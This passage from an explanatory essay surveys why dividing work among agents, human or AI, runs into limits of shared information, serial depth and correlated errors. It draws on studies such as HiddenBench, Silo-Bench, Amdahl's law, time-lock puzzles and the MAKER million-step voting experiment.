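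In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed that better methods cannot remove this difficulty in general. They proved that finding the best joint plan for two or more agents with separate observations, over a fixed number of steps, is NEXP-complete. The corresponding problem for a single agent, which may also see only part of the situation, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as its square or cube, say), though it may need a very long time. NEXP contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. NEXP-complete problems are proven to take more than polynomial time. Most theorists believe this is also true of PSPACE-complete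 problems, but nobody has proved it.

The result concerns finding the best plan in the worst case, so good plans may be much easier to find. It also depends on how little the agents can tell each other. If they could share everything they saw immediately and without penalty, they would be in the same position as one agent with all their observations. Planning skill cannot make up for the missing information. Even a brilliant planner who writes the instructions for both guards can win no more than three times in four, while a much less able planner who sees both lights can win every time.

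### Facts that nobody mentions

People often fail to share what they know even when they are free to talk. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985, using a setup that researchers now call a hidden profile. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. In some groups, every member read the full descriptions. In others, the experimenters scattered the best candidate's strengths among the members, so each knew only a few. Together the members still had all the facts, but someone who relied on their own share would tend to prefer a worse candidate, and discussion usually failed to correct this.

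*Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of the many studies that followed. Groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and they found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave the same kind of problem to language models. In one of their scenarios, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has a bridge and well-supplied hotels, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold a similar pair of facts about the tunnel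 to East Town. The right choice is North Hill, which still has a driveway. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

On three such tasks, people chose correctly 60 per cent of the time when they had all the facts. When the facts were divided among them, they chose correctly 13 per cent of the time before discussion and 39 per cent after it. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 73, 1 and 23 per cent.

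Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks, and ran it on 15 models, mostly in groups of four. Groups with the facts divided among their members were right 30.1 per cent of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent in groups, 31 points below its score with all the facts. Groups of three gained 35 points from discussion, while groups of seven gained less than one. This is weak evidence that larger groups do worse, because most group sizes had only five or seven tasks, and different sizes had different tasks.

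To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks. In one version, the software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round. In a third, the researchers told each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the current favourite might be wrong, before everyone weighed the evidence and voted.

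| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion with a summary after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange of facts, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts disclosed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

These agents clearly failed to share the facts, since they combined them well once all the facts were shared. The structured exchange produced most of the improvement, even though nobody told the agents that their information differed. Simply asking them to share everything helped less, raising GPT-4.1 to only 47 per cent on the three original tasks.

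The choice of tasks partly explains why combining the facts looks so easy. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 57 of the 65 tasks, and kept only those that it solved at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts. They therefore excluded problems that are hard to solve even with all the facts.

### Computing with scattered data

Combining information is harder when the agents hold large amounts of data and have to calculate something from all of it. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the input of each of 30 programming problems equally among 2 to 100 agents. Depending on the version, the agents could message one another, broadcast to everyone or share files, and they chose what to say. Every agent had to submit the complete answer.

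DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average success rate of the three open-weight models, at 36.9 per cent, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 16.9 per cent and Qwen3-Next at 8.2 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 62 per cent on problems such as finding the largest number, where every agent can send one result to a collector. It reached 35 per cent on problems such as running totals, where each agent mainly needs results from its neighbours. On problems such as sorting, where any agent may need data from any other, it reached 12 per cent, and it never succeeded with 50 or more agents. The first two kinds of problem both need a number of messages roughly proportional to the number of agents, so the minimum amount of communication cannot explain the difference between 62 and 35 per cent.

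Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single GPT-OSS-120B agent. It beat the team on every kind of problem and at every size, though it fell far short of the ideal centre in Ao's theorem. On the easiest kind of problem, with the data for two agents, the single agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the team 82 per cent. With the data for a hundred agents, those rates fell to 20 and 10 per cent. The single agent could take in all the data at once, so these results do not cover material too large for one context, and that is the main practical reason to divide it.

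Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to combine what they have gathered. However, their own classification of about 300 runs, successful ones included, shows that agents also failed to gather the data in many runs. The most common fault, in 37 per cent of the runs, was that agents answered before they had collected enough data. One agent answered after hearing from only 28 of 100. In 30 per cent, agents settled on different answers, and in 29 per cent they had all the data and still miscalculated. (A run could have more than one of these faults.) Liu and colleagues also point out that many answers were nearly right, but this doesn't show that the agents had all the data, because an agent that misses a few numbers can still come close to the right total.

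The pattern of communication also matters. *AgentsNet* (2025), which has groups of agents solve problems about networks, cites studies in which the size and shape of a group's network strongly affected whether people could coordinate. In Silo-Bench, agents that had to find the largest number spontaneously made one agent the collector, the most efficient arrangement for that task. But on sorting and similar problems, a collector made the results worse because one agent had to process more data than it could handle.

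## Steps that cannot start until earlier ones finish

Even workers who share everything they know may have to wait for one another. With the lock whose dials must be solved in order, nine of ten people stood idle, partly because they had only one lock. If 100 people had a copy each, they could each try a different setting of the first dial at the same time. One would hear a click and tell the others, and they would all move on to the second dial. They would open the lock in ten rounds, while one person needs about 500 trials.

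The crowd's method involves 1,000 trials in total, but its serial depth is ten, because its longest chain of dependent steps is ten rounds. More people can reduce the depth further, but each extra dial per round multiplies the number of people needed by 100. With 10,000 people, each can try a different setting of two dials together in each round, so five rounds are enough. Opening the lock in a single round takes 10<sup>20</sup> people.

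Some tasks that seem to require a long chain of steps can be done with a much shorter one. One person adding 1,024 numbers to a running total must do 1,023 additions in sequence. But if 512 people add the numbers in pairs, 256 of them add the results in pairs, and so on, they finish in ten rounds.

If a method takes *W* equal steps in total and its longest chain has *D* of them, then *p* workers need at least *D* rounds and at least *W*/*p*. If nobody stands idle while a step is ready, they need at most

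$$D+\frac{W-D}{p}$$

The second term shrinks as workers join, while the first stays as it is.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that even a small serial part severely limits what extra processors can achieve. Suppose a job takes one worker one unit of time. A fraction *s* of it has to run in sequence, and the rest divides perfectly among *N* workers. The job then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*, so the speed-up is

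$$S(N)=\frac{1}{s+\dfrac{1-s}{N}}$$

If a project takes one worker 100 hours, and ten of those hours are steps that must be done in sequence, a hundred workers can split the other ninety hours and finish in 10.9 hours, about 9.2 times as fast. A thousand workers need 10.09 hours. The project takes at least ten hours however many workers join, so the speed-up never exceeds 10. A single worker who does every step twenty times as fast finishes in five hours.

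John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. If the divisible part of the project grows to 9,000 hours while the serial part stays at ten, a hundred workers finish in 100 hours what would take one worker 9,010, a speed-up of about 90. Both calculations are correct, but Gustafson's applies to a group that wants to do as much as possible in a fixed time, and it doesn't help anyone who needs the original project sooner. Both also assume that the workers split the divisible part perfectly and spend no time communicating.

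### Circuits and an unproved conjecture

Amdahl's law takes the serial part of a task as given. To study which problems have an unavoidable serial part, theorists compare two classes of problems. P contains those that one computer can solve in polynomial time. NC contains those that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Adding up a list of numbers is in NC, because doubling the list adds only one round of parallel additions.

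The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside NC is the circuit value problem, which is to find the final output of a circuit given its inputs. A circuit is a network of gates that each turn zeros and ones into a single zero or one. An AND gate, for instance, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. One person can easily solve the problem by working out each gate after the gates that feed it. If a million gates form a thousand layers of a thousand, a thousand workers can do one layer per round and finish in a thousand rounds, but any additional workers would have nothing to do.

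A second team could try to start in the middle of the circuit. If only one wire ran from the first half to the second, that team could work out the output for both possible values of the wire and pick the right one when the first team finished, which would nearly halve the time. With a thousand wires, the second team would have to prepare for 2<sup>1000</sup> cases, a number with 302 digits. A long chain of steps is therefore a serious obstacle only if a lot of information passes along it.

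Every problem in P can be translated into a circuit value problem, and many processors working in parallel can do the translation quickly. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore give one for every problem in P. Theorists call problems with this property P-complete. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) observe in *Limits to Parallel Computation* that all of these problems appear to lack highly parallel solutions.

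"Inherently sequential" usually means P-complete, and the label is correct only if NC, the class of problems with fast parallel algorithms, differs from P. That is a conjecture, supported by a long record of failed attempts to find such algorithms for P-complete problems. The course notes *Parallel complexity theory* explain why P-completeness is still useful evidence that a problem is hard to parallelize. If a new problem is only known to be at least as hard as one problem that has resisted these attempts, people may simply have been unlucky with the old one. P-completeness is stronger evidence because it means the new problem is at least as hard as every problem in P that has resisted them.

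Even if the conjecture is true, it rules out only a very large reduction in time. The thousand workers above still finish a thousand times sooner than one.

### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner set out to design a computation that extra computers would not speed up. They wanted to encrypt a message, such as a sealed auction bid or a diary meant to stay closed for fifty years, so that nobody could read it until a chosen time had passed. A short encryption key would not work, because many machines can share the search for it and one may find it early by luck.

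In their puzzle, the setter multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product *n*, a starting number *a* and a number of steps *t*. The solver squares *a*, divides by *n*, keeps the remainder, squares that, and repeats this *t* times. The result reveals the key to the message:

$$a^{2^{t}} \bmod n$$

With *n* = 253 and *a* = 2, for example, ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. (The third number is 3 because 16 squared is 256, which is 3 more than 253.) Each squaring uses the previous remainder, so a second computer cannot begin a later squaring early and can help only a little, with the arithmetic inside a single squaring.

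The setter has a shortcut because they know that 253 is 11 × 23. They work out (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 and replace the exponent 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, with its remainder on division by 220, which is 144. The answer is again 71. The shortcut is little faster when there are only ten squarings, but with trillions of squarings and an *n* of 2,000 binary digits, the setter needs only a few thousand multiplications. Anyone can factor 253 and use the same shortcut, but for a large enough *n*, factoring takes far longer than doing all the squarings.

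In 1999 Ronald Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Its solution would open a time capsule, ideally after another 35 years. Rivest later explained how he estimated the work needed in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A computer of the time could do about 3,000 squarings a second, and he expected speeds to rise by 22 per cent a year until 2012 and 7.5 per cent a year after that. He therefore made the puzzle require about 80 trillion squarings, which would have taken more than 800 years at the 1999 speed.

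Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) says this took him three years and three months, which works out at about 780,000 squarings a second. Rivest's forecast had implied about 65,000 a second for 2019. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Fabrot used an ordinary Intel processor. A team running a new squaring algorithm on a programmable chip finished on 10 May after two months, at roughly 15 million squarings a second.

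Rivest was off by 15 years in predicting how fast a single step would become, but both solvers still had to do all 80 trillion steps. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, a speed superintelligence would do the squarings faster, while a collective superintelligence made up of ordinary solvers would gain almost nothing. A quality superintelligence clever enough to factor *n* would skip nearly all of them.

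We are also assuming that the squarings cannot be split among processors. Rotem and Segev (2020), in *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, give this some support. They show that any faster method that uses only general arithmetic operations, and does not exploit how the numbers are written, would also yield a way to factor *n*. A related assumption has already failed for MinRoot, a scheme that used repeated exponentiation modulo a known prime. Other researchers later found that enough processors could speed it up.

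### Slow to compute, quick to check

The MinRoot case comes from Boneh, Bünz and Fisch, in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*. A verifiable delay function is a calculation that takes a set time, even on a parallel computer, but whose result anyone can check quickly. Such functions can produce public random numbers that no participant can manipulate, because nobody learns the result in time to act on it.

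A time-lock puzzle does not quite qualify, since a stranger who is told that the answer is 71 has no obvious way to confirm it without either the factors or all ten squarings. Benjamin Wesolowski found a way around this. The checker picks a random prime ℓ, and the solver divides 2<sup>t</sup> by ℓ to get a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*. The solver then sends π = *a<sup>q</sup>* mod *n*, and the checker accepts the answer *h* if

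$$h=\pi^{\ell}\,a^{r} \bmod n$$

In the small example, suppose the checker picks the prime 7. Since 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, the solver sends π = 2<sup>146</sup> mod 253, which is 31. The checker works out 31<sup>7</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> mod 253 and gets 71, as claimed. To pass the check with a wrong answer, a solver would have to find a π that works for a prime the checker chose only after seeing that answer. Boneh and colleagues explain that the method is secure only if nobody can do this, and that it fails if the solver knows the factors of *n*.

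If the solver does about a billion squarings, the checker can find *r* in about thirty multiplications and also needs two small exponentiations. Producing the proof might add one per cent to the solver's time. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, in which volunteers' computers look for very large primes, uses such proofs to confirm that its members have done their tests correctly.

Many workers can also check a chain that they could not have computed together. If Fabrot had written down the remainder after every billion squarings, 80,000 computers like his could each have repeated one stretch and finished in a little over twenty minutes. They could all have started at once because each would have taken its starting remainder from the record.

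A high serial depth and a lack of checks are therefore separate obstacles. Repeated squaring has an enormous serial depth, yet anyone can verify any step or the final answer. Simon's silent lock has no local checks, but its serial depth is one, because every trial can run at once with enough copies of the lock.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) claim that progress on many important machine learning tasks requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They object that researchers usually report computation as one number, which makes a wide, shallow calculation look the same as a narrow, deep one.

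The argument has two parts, one of which concerns the models. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Earlier work showed that one such pass, with limited numerical precision and a network of polynomial size, can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. A model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers avoids this limit, because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones.

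Liu and colleagues also propose that predicting physical systems, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are, in general, inherently serial tasks. One example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules describe the system, but predicting a cell's colour many steps later is P-complete. Colliding billiard balls can also simulate any computer, so a general method for predicting where they end up must be at least as hard to parallelise as running a program.

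A calculation can take many steps without being deep. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from noise and clean it up over many passes. Liu and colleagues prove that if each pass has constant depth, the model can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, no matter how many passes it makes. The proof assumes that the model is well trained and that the complexity of its output does not grow with the problem. They cite earlier work in which a diffusion language model did about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024.

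They also cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck on four sets of mathematics problems, in which one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. In a simulated walking task, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096.

These results fit the hypothesis but are a weak test of it. In a majority vote, every participant attempts the whole problem and nobody builds on anyone else's work, so the experiments provide little evidence about teams that divide a problem. The theory also applies only loosely to the tasks. Liu and colleagues compare school mathematics to the circuit value problem because each quantity depends on earlier ones. But P-completeness describes how a problem behaves as it grows without limit, and a school problem may have only eight steps.

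Liu and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their argument. Their claims are about the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most of the cases that occur in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For problems harder than those in P, the amount of computation may matter more than its order. The argument also assumes that some problems in P cannot be greatly sped up by parallel methods, which is essentially the same unproved conjecture as before.

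If the hypothesis holds, a relay of agents can still reach great depth, although errors may build up. Adding agents who all work at the same time would not increase the depth they can reach.

### More code, few more releases

Amdahl's law also applies when a tool speeds up one stage of a process but not the others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this effect in software development. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as the developers adopted three generations of AI tools. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. The second writes and edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on an assigned task.

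The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three, as multiples of what they would otherwise have produced.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

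Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links. AI produces more code, but people still have to review it, merge it and decide when to release it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with further human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. A low elasticity means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), the output of a stage is

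$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where *X* is the work that arrives from the stage before and *H* is the human effort. Doubling *X* raises *Y* by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited amount of *X* raises it by only 26 per cent. If both exponents of −3 became −1 and the outer exponent became −1 too, this would be Amdahl's law, and an unlimited *X* would double *Y*. The estimated bottleneck is thus tighter than one would expect if developers merely saved time on coding and spent it on the remaining work.

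Slow human review is one plausible cause. A project that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule and put more into each version, so the number of releases would understate the gain. Some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody meant to release, or longer code that does the same job. Developers may also have started larger projects that they haven't finished.

App store data can partly test whether releases understate the gain. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The share of apps that failed to reach even a modest audience went up. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users had not yet discovered them, and the data cannot show which.

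The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so this was not an experiment. To compensate, Demirer and colleagues compared each of them with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They found no difference in trend before adoption, and they could compare their estimates for autocomplete with an earlier field experiment. If adopters were just more energetic, all the measures should have risen, so that alone would not explain why code rose so much more than releases. It is harder to rule out that some developers adopted a tool at the start of a big project, when they would have written a lot of code before the first release even without AI. The study mostly covers public projects, leaves out software that firms write for internal use, and measures quality only indirectly.

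It also cannot show that software development has a high serial depth. Pull requests may be waiting only because there are too few reviewers, and additional reviewers, human or AI, could read separate pull requests at the same time. But more reviewers would not shorten the wait for a team that has to see how users react to one version before it can design the next.

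## Long chains of steps that can each be checked

A long chain of steps takes time and gives workers many chances to make a mistake. If each step goes right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). A chain of 1,000 steps, like the assembly of Tempus's watch, succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of finishing a million steps, a worker can make no more than about one error per 1.4 million steps on average.

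A reliable check after each step prevents errors from being carried forward, because a worker can retry the step until it is right. A worker who is right only 60 per cent of the time then needs 1.7 attempts per step on average. Even a worker who is right one time in a hundred can finish the chain, at about 100 attempts per step. If there is no such check, several workers can do the same step separately and see whether they agree.

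In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used such votes to guide language models through a very long chain of steps. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves (2<sup>20</sup> − 1).

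MAKER uses new agents for each move. Each agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of all the disks, and returns its move and the resulting position. Several agents answer separately, and the software keeps collecting answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format before counting votes. The agents for the next move receive the winning move and position, but none of the earlier history.

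### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, such as right, wrong, right, right, right for *k* = 3. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner has exactly *k* more votes than the loser in both, so the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>k</sup> times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a partner of this kind, with the same ratio, so the right answer is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>k</sup> times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of the two wins eventually, which means that the right answer wins with probability

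$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million steps, and a chain of a million steps succeeds about 36 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes raises this to 99 per cent. The next table gives the smallest lead needed for a million-step chain to succeed at least 95 per cent of the time.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead *k* | Success over a million steps | Average votes per step |
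|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 99% | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 98% | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 96% | 210 |
| 51% | 420 | 95% | 21,000 |

If a worker is right less than 50 per cent of the time, requiring a larger lead in the vote makes the result worse, because the vote favours the wrong answer. The worker who was right 60 per cent of the time needed 1.7 attempts per step with a click, and removing the click multiplies the work by more than 100.

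The formula is pessimistic when wrong votes scatter over many answers, because the right answer can then win with much less than half of the votes, as long as no single wrong answer gets more.

Longer chains need only slightly larger leads. When a chain grows from a million steps to a billion, *k* rises from 4 to 6 if each vote is 99 per cent accurate, and from 8 to 11 if each is 90 per cent accurate. The voters on one step can work at the same time, but the next step has to wait for their decision, so the serial depth of the chain stays the same.

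Voting works much less well when each agent handles a long stretch of the task. If each agent made 1,000 moves at 99 per cent accuracy, only one list in 23,000 would be entirely right, and the software would have to collect tens of thousands of lists before two correct ones matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent. At 99 per cent accuracy, the cost per move is about 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per agent as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000.

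### The 20-disk run

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often each candidate got a single step wrong. They then calculated the lead each would need for a 95 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle, and how much that run would cost.

| Model | Errors per step | Lead *k* | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
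| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | – | – |

MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked cheaper, but the service that ran it was less dependable. With a required lead of three votes, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The voting formula had predicted about a 99 per cent chance of this, compared with less than 1 per cent for a lead of two.

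The table also shows how accurate a weak agent must be before extra votes can make up for its errors. gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini, but it needs about a hundred votes per step, which makes it twelve times as expensive overall. Llama 3.2 3B got every sampled step wrong, so no number of votes would help it.

Single models had done far worse on this puzzle. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, reports that an Apple study found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. Those models had to produce the whole list of moves themselves. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program of a few lines also solves the puzzle, but they chose it to measure how long a chain of steps language models can follow.

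### What the agents did not have to do

Every prompt contained the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns between, to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. An agent looked at the previous move to see which half of the rule applied, compared the top disks of two pegs if necessary, and wrote out the new position. No agent had to work out how to solve the puzzle, so the run tested only whether agents can follow instructions a million times. However, language models most often propose this same strategy when nobody gives them one, so the prompts did not supply a rare insight.

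The position of the disks also works unusually well as a message from one agent to the next. Each disk is on one of three pegs, and the order on a peg follows from the sizes, so there are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, possible positions. It takes 32 bits to specify one of them, and one more bit to record whether the smallest disk moved last. With those 33 bits, an agent knows everything it needs to know about the earlier moves, however many there were. Anchan and Sen (2026) point out in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that a million-step chain needs handoffs this complete, because even perfect voting cannot save it if each handoff loses more than about a millionth of the reliability.

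The last condition is that at every step, not just on average, no wrong answer may be more likely than the right one. Suppose that at one step out of the million, the right answer gets 40 per cent of the votes and a single wrong answer gets the rest. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins that step 23 per cent of the time, so the whole run fails at least 77 per cent of the time even if every other step is perfect. Raising the required lead to ten cuts the right answer's chance of winning that step to under 2 per cent.

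MAKER came closest to this at step 10,241, which took 18 rounds of voting. The third peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. Some agents read the list of disks from the wrong end, took 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Two groups of wrong votes contained this illegal move, but they counted as different answers because disk 13 was at the start of the list in one group and at the end in the other. If the agents had all put it in the same place, their votes would have counted together for one wrong answer.

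Before the run, the researchers tried gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps. It made about 22 errors in each trial, and no step went wrong both times, which is good evidence that the errors did not cluster on a few dozen of those steps. But the trials were very unlikely to reveal a single bad step in a million, because a sample of 10,000 would miss it 99 per cent of the time.

Discarding suspect answers helped mainly with repeated errors of this kind. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so removing them barely changed the average error rate. But when Meyerson and colleagues rejected badly formatted answers instead of trying to repair them, as they had before, the first two votes were both wrong at fewer steps.

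### From disks to organisations

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that systems like MAKER may be able to solve problems "at the level of organizations and societies", and mention skyscrapers, hospitals and tax returns. Their evidence is one puzzle with a known solution. Cognizant describes the result more narrowly, as "flawless execution of a known plan", and presents planning and generating ideas as the next step.

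Processing tax returns comes fairly close to the conditions of the puzzle. The law and the forms define most of the steps, the file holds most of what an agent needs to know, and two agents who apply the same rule should get the same figure. Only parts of running a hospital meet these conditions. Much of the work is deciding what to do next, and a short message can't contain everything about a patient that might matter later. Votes are also harder to count, because two sensible treatment plans are rarely identical, so somebody has to decide whether they count as the same answer.

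Unlike the puzzle, organisations can survive errors. A clerk who notices a wrong figure in March can correct it in April, so a process with a million steps can succeed even if some of them go wrong. MAKER's standard of zero errors is therefore stricter than most work requires, and we can learn little from its run about how well agents notice and repair mistakes made much earlier in a chain.

In a preliminary experiment, agents voted both on how to split a multiplication into parts and on the answers to those parts. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. The agents did a little more than follow a given plan, though methods for splitting up a multiplication are taught in school.

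### When the voters make the same mistake

The voting formula assumes that votes are independent. Two copies of one model have the same training and usually the same prompt, so a question that misleads one will often mislead the other. Anchan and Sen describe this with a simple model of a shared shock. In a share ρ of cases, all the voters copy a single draw, which is wrong with the usual probability ε. In the remaining cases they err independently. If *B<sub>N</sub>* is the chance that most of *N* independent voters are wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

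$$E(N)=\rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\,B_N$$

As long as ε is below one half, adding voters shrinks *B<sub>N</sub>* towards zero but leaves the first term unchanged, so the group's error rate never falls below ρε. If each voter errs 10 per cent of the time and ρ is 0.2, a group of three errs 4.2 per cent of the time, a group of eleven 2.02 per cent, and a group of a million 2 per cent. A chain of 100 such steps, with a million voters at each, would finish without an error only 13 per cent of the time.

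MAKER needed far more independence than that. At an error rate of 0.22 per cent per vote, the shared cases had to make up less than about 0.03 per cent of all steps for it to have even a one-in-two chance of finishing.

The floor of ρε is specific to the shared-shock model, as Anchan and Sen stress. In general, voting fails on exactly the questions that voters are more likely than not to get wrong, and the correlation between two voters does not determine how many such questions there are. For example, suppose a model errs 40 per cent of the time on a fifth of a test's questions and 2.5 per cent of the time on the rest. Its overall error rate is 10 per cent, and the errors of two copies have a correlation of 0.25. A large enough vote would still get every question right, whereas a shared shock with the same error rate and correlation would leave 2.5 per cent of them wrong. For a voter with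 an error rate of 5.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.12, Anchan and Sen calculate a floor of 0.7 per cent under a shared shock, but without that assumption the floor could be anywhere from zero to 3.1 per cent.

Correlation does determine how quickly extra voters stop helping. If the average correlation between two voters is ρ, the share of wrong votes varies as much from case to case as it would with

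$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters, and this never exceeds 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, whose vote is no steadier than that of about ten independent ones.

Measured correlations between answers from one model are often much higher than that. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports values from 0.53 to 0.97 for repeated samples. By the formula above, any number of such samples is worth less than two independent voters. Extra samples mostly repeat the model's most common answer, so the accuracy of a large vote approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right.

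An agent could also spend the same effort thinking for longer. Anchan and Sen compare *N* votes with one agent that thinks *N* times as long. They note that longer thinking has an error floor too, since some errors remain however long the agent thinks. For large *N*, the method with the lower floor is more accurate. In their illustration, an agent's error rate starts at 16 per cent and never falls below 8 per cent with longer thinking, so under a shared shock voting is more accurate only if ρ is below about one half. High correlations between samples would thus help explain why one long chain of reasoning beat a vote among shorter ones in Aggarwal and Welleck's experiments.

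### Do different models make different mistakes?

One remedy is to let different models vote, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on large collections of multiple-choice results, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. With three wrong options, two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The pairs tested agreed substantially more often, and two Llama models, one built on the other, agreed 97 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even after accounting for what they had in common.

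Panels of language models that judge other models' answers show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that its panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, that judges after the fifth added almost nothing, and that no way of weighting the votes fixed this. Nine votes are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones when their average correlation is about 0.39, according to the formula for correlated voters.

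Using models from several companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. Two Gemini models, from the same provider, had a correlation of 0.40. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07. Adding weaker models to a panel therefore makes its votes more independent, but weaker models are also wrong more often, and the most independent panel did not always have the most accurate majority.

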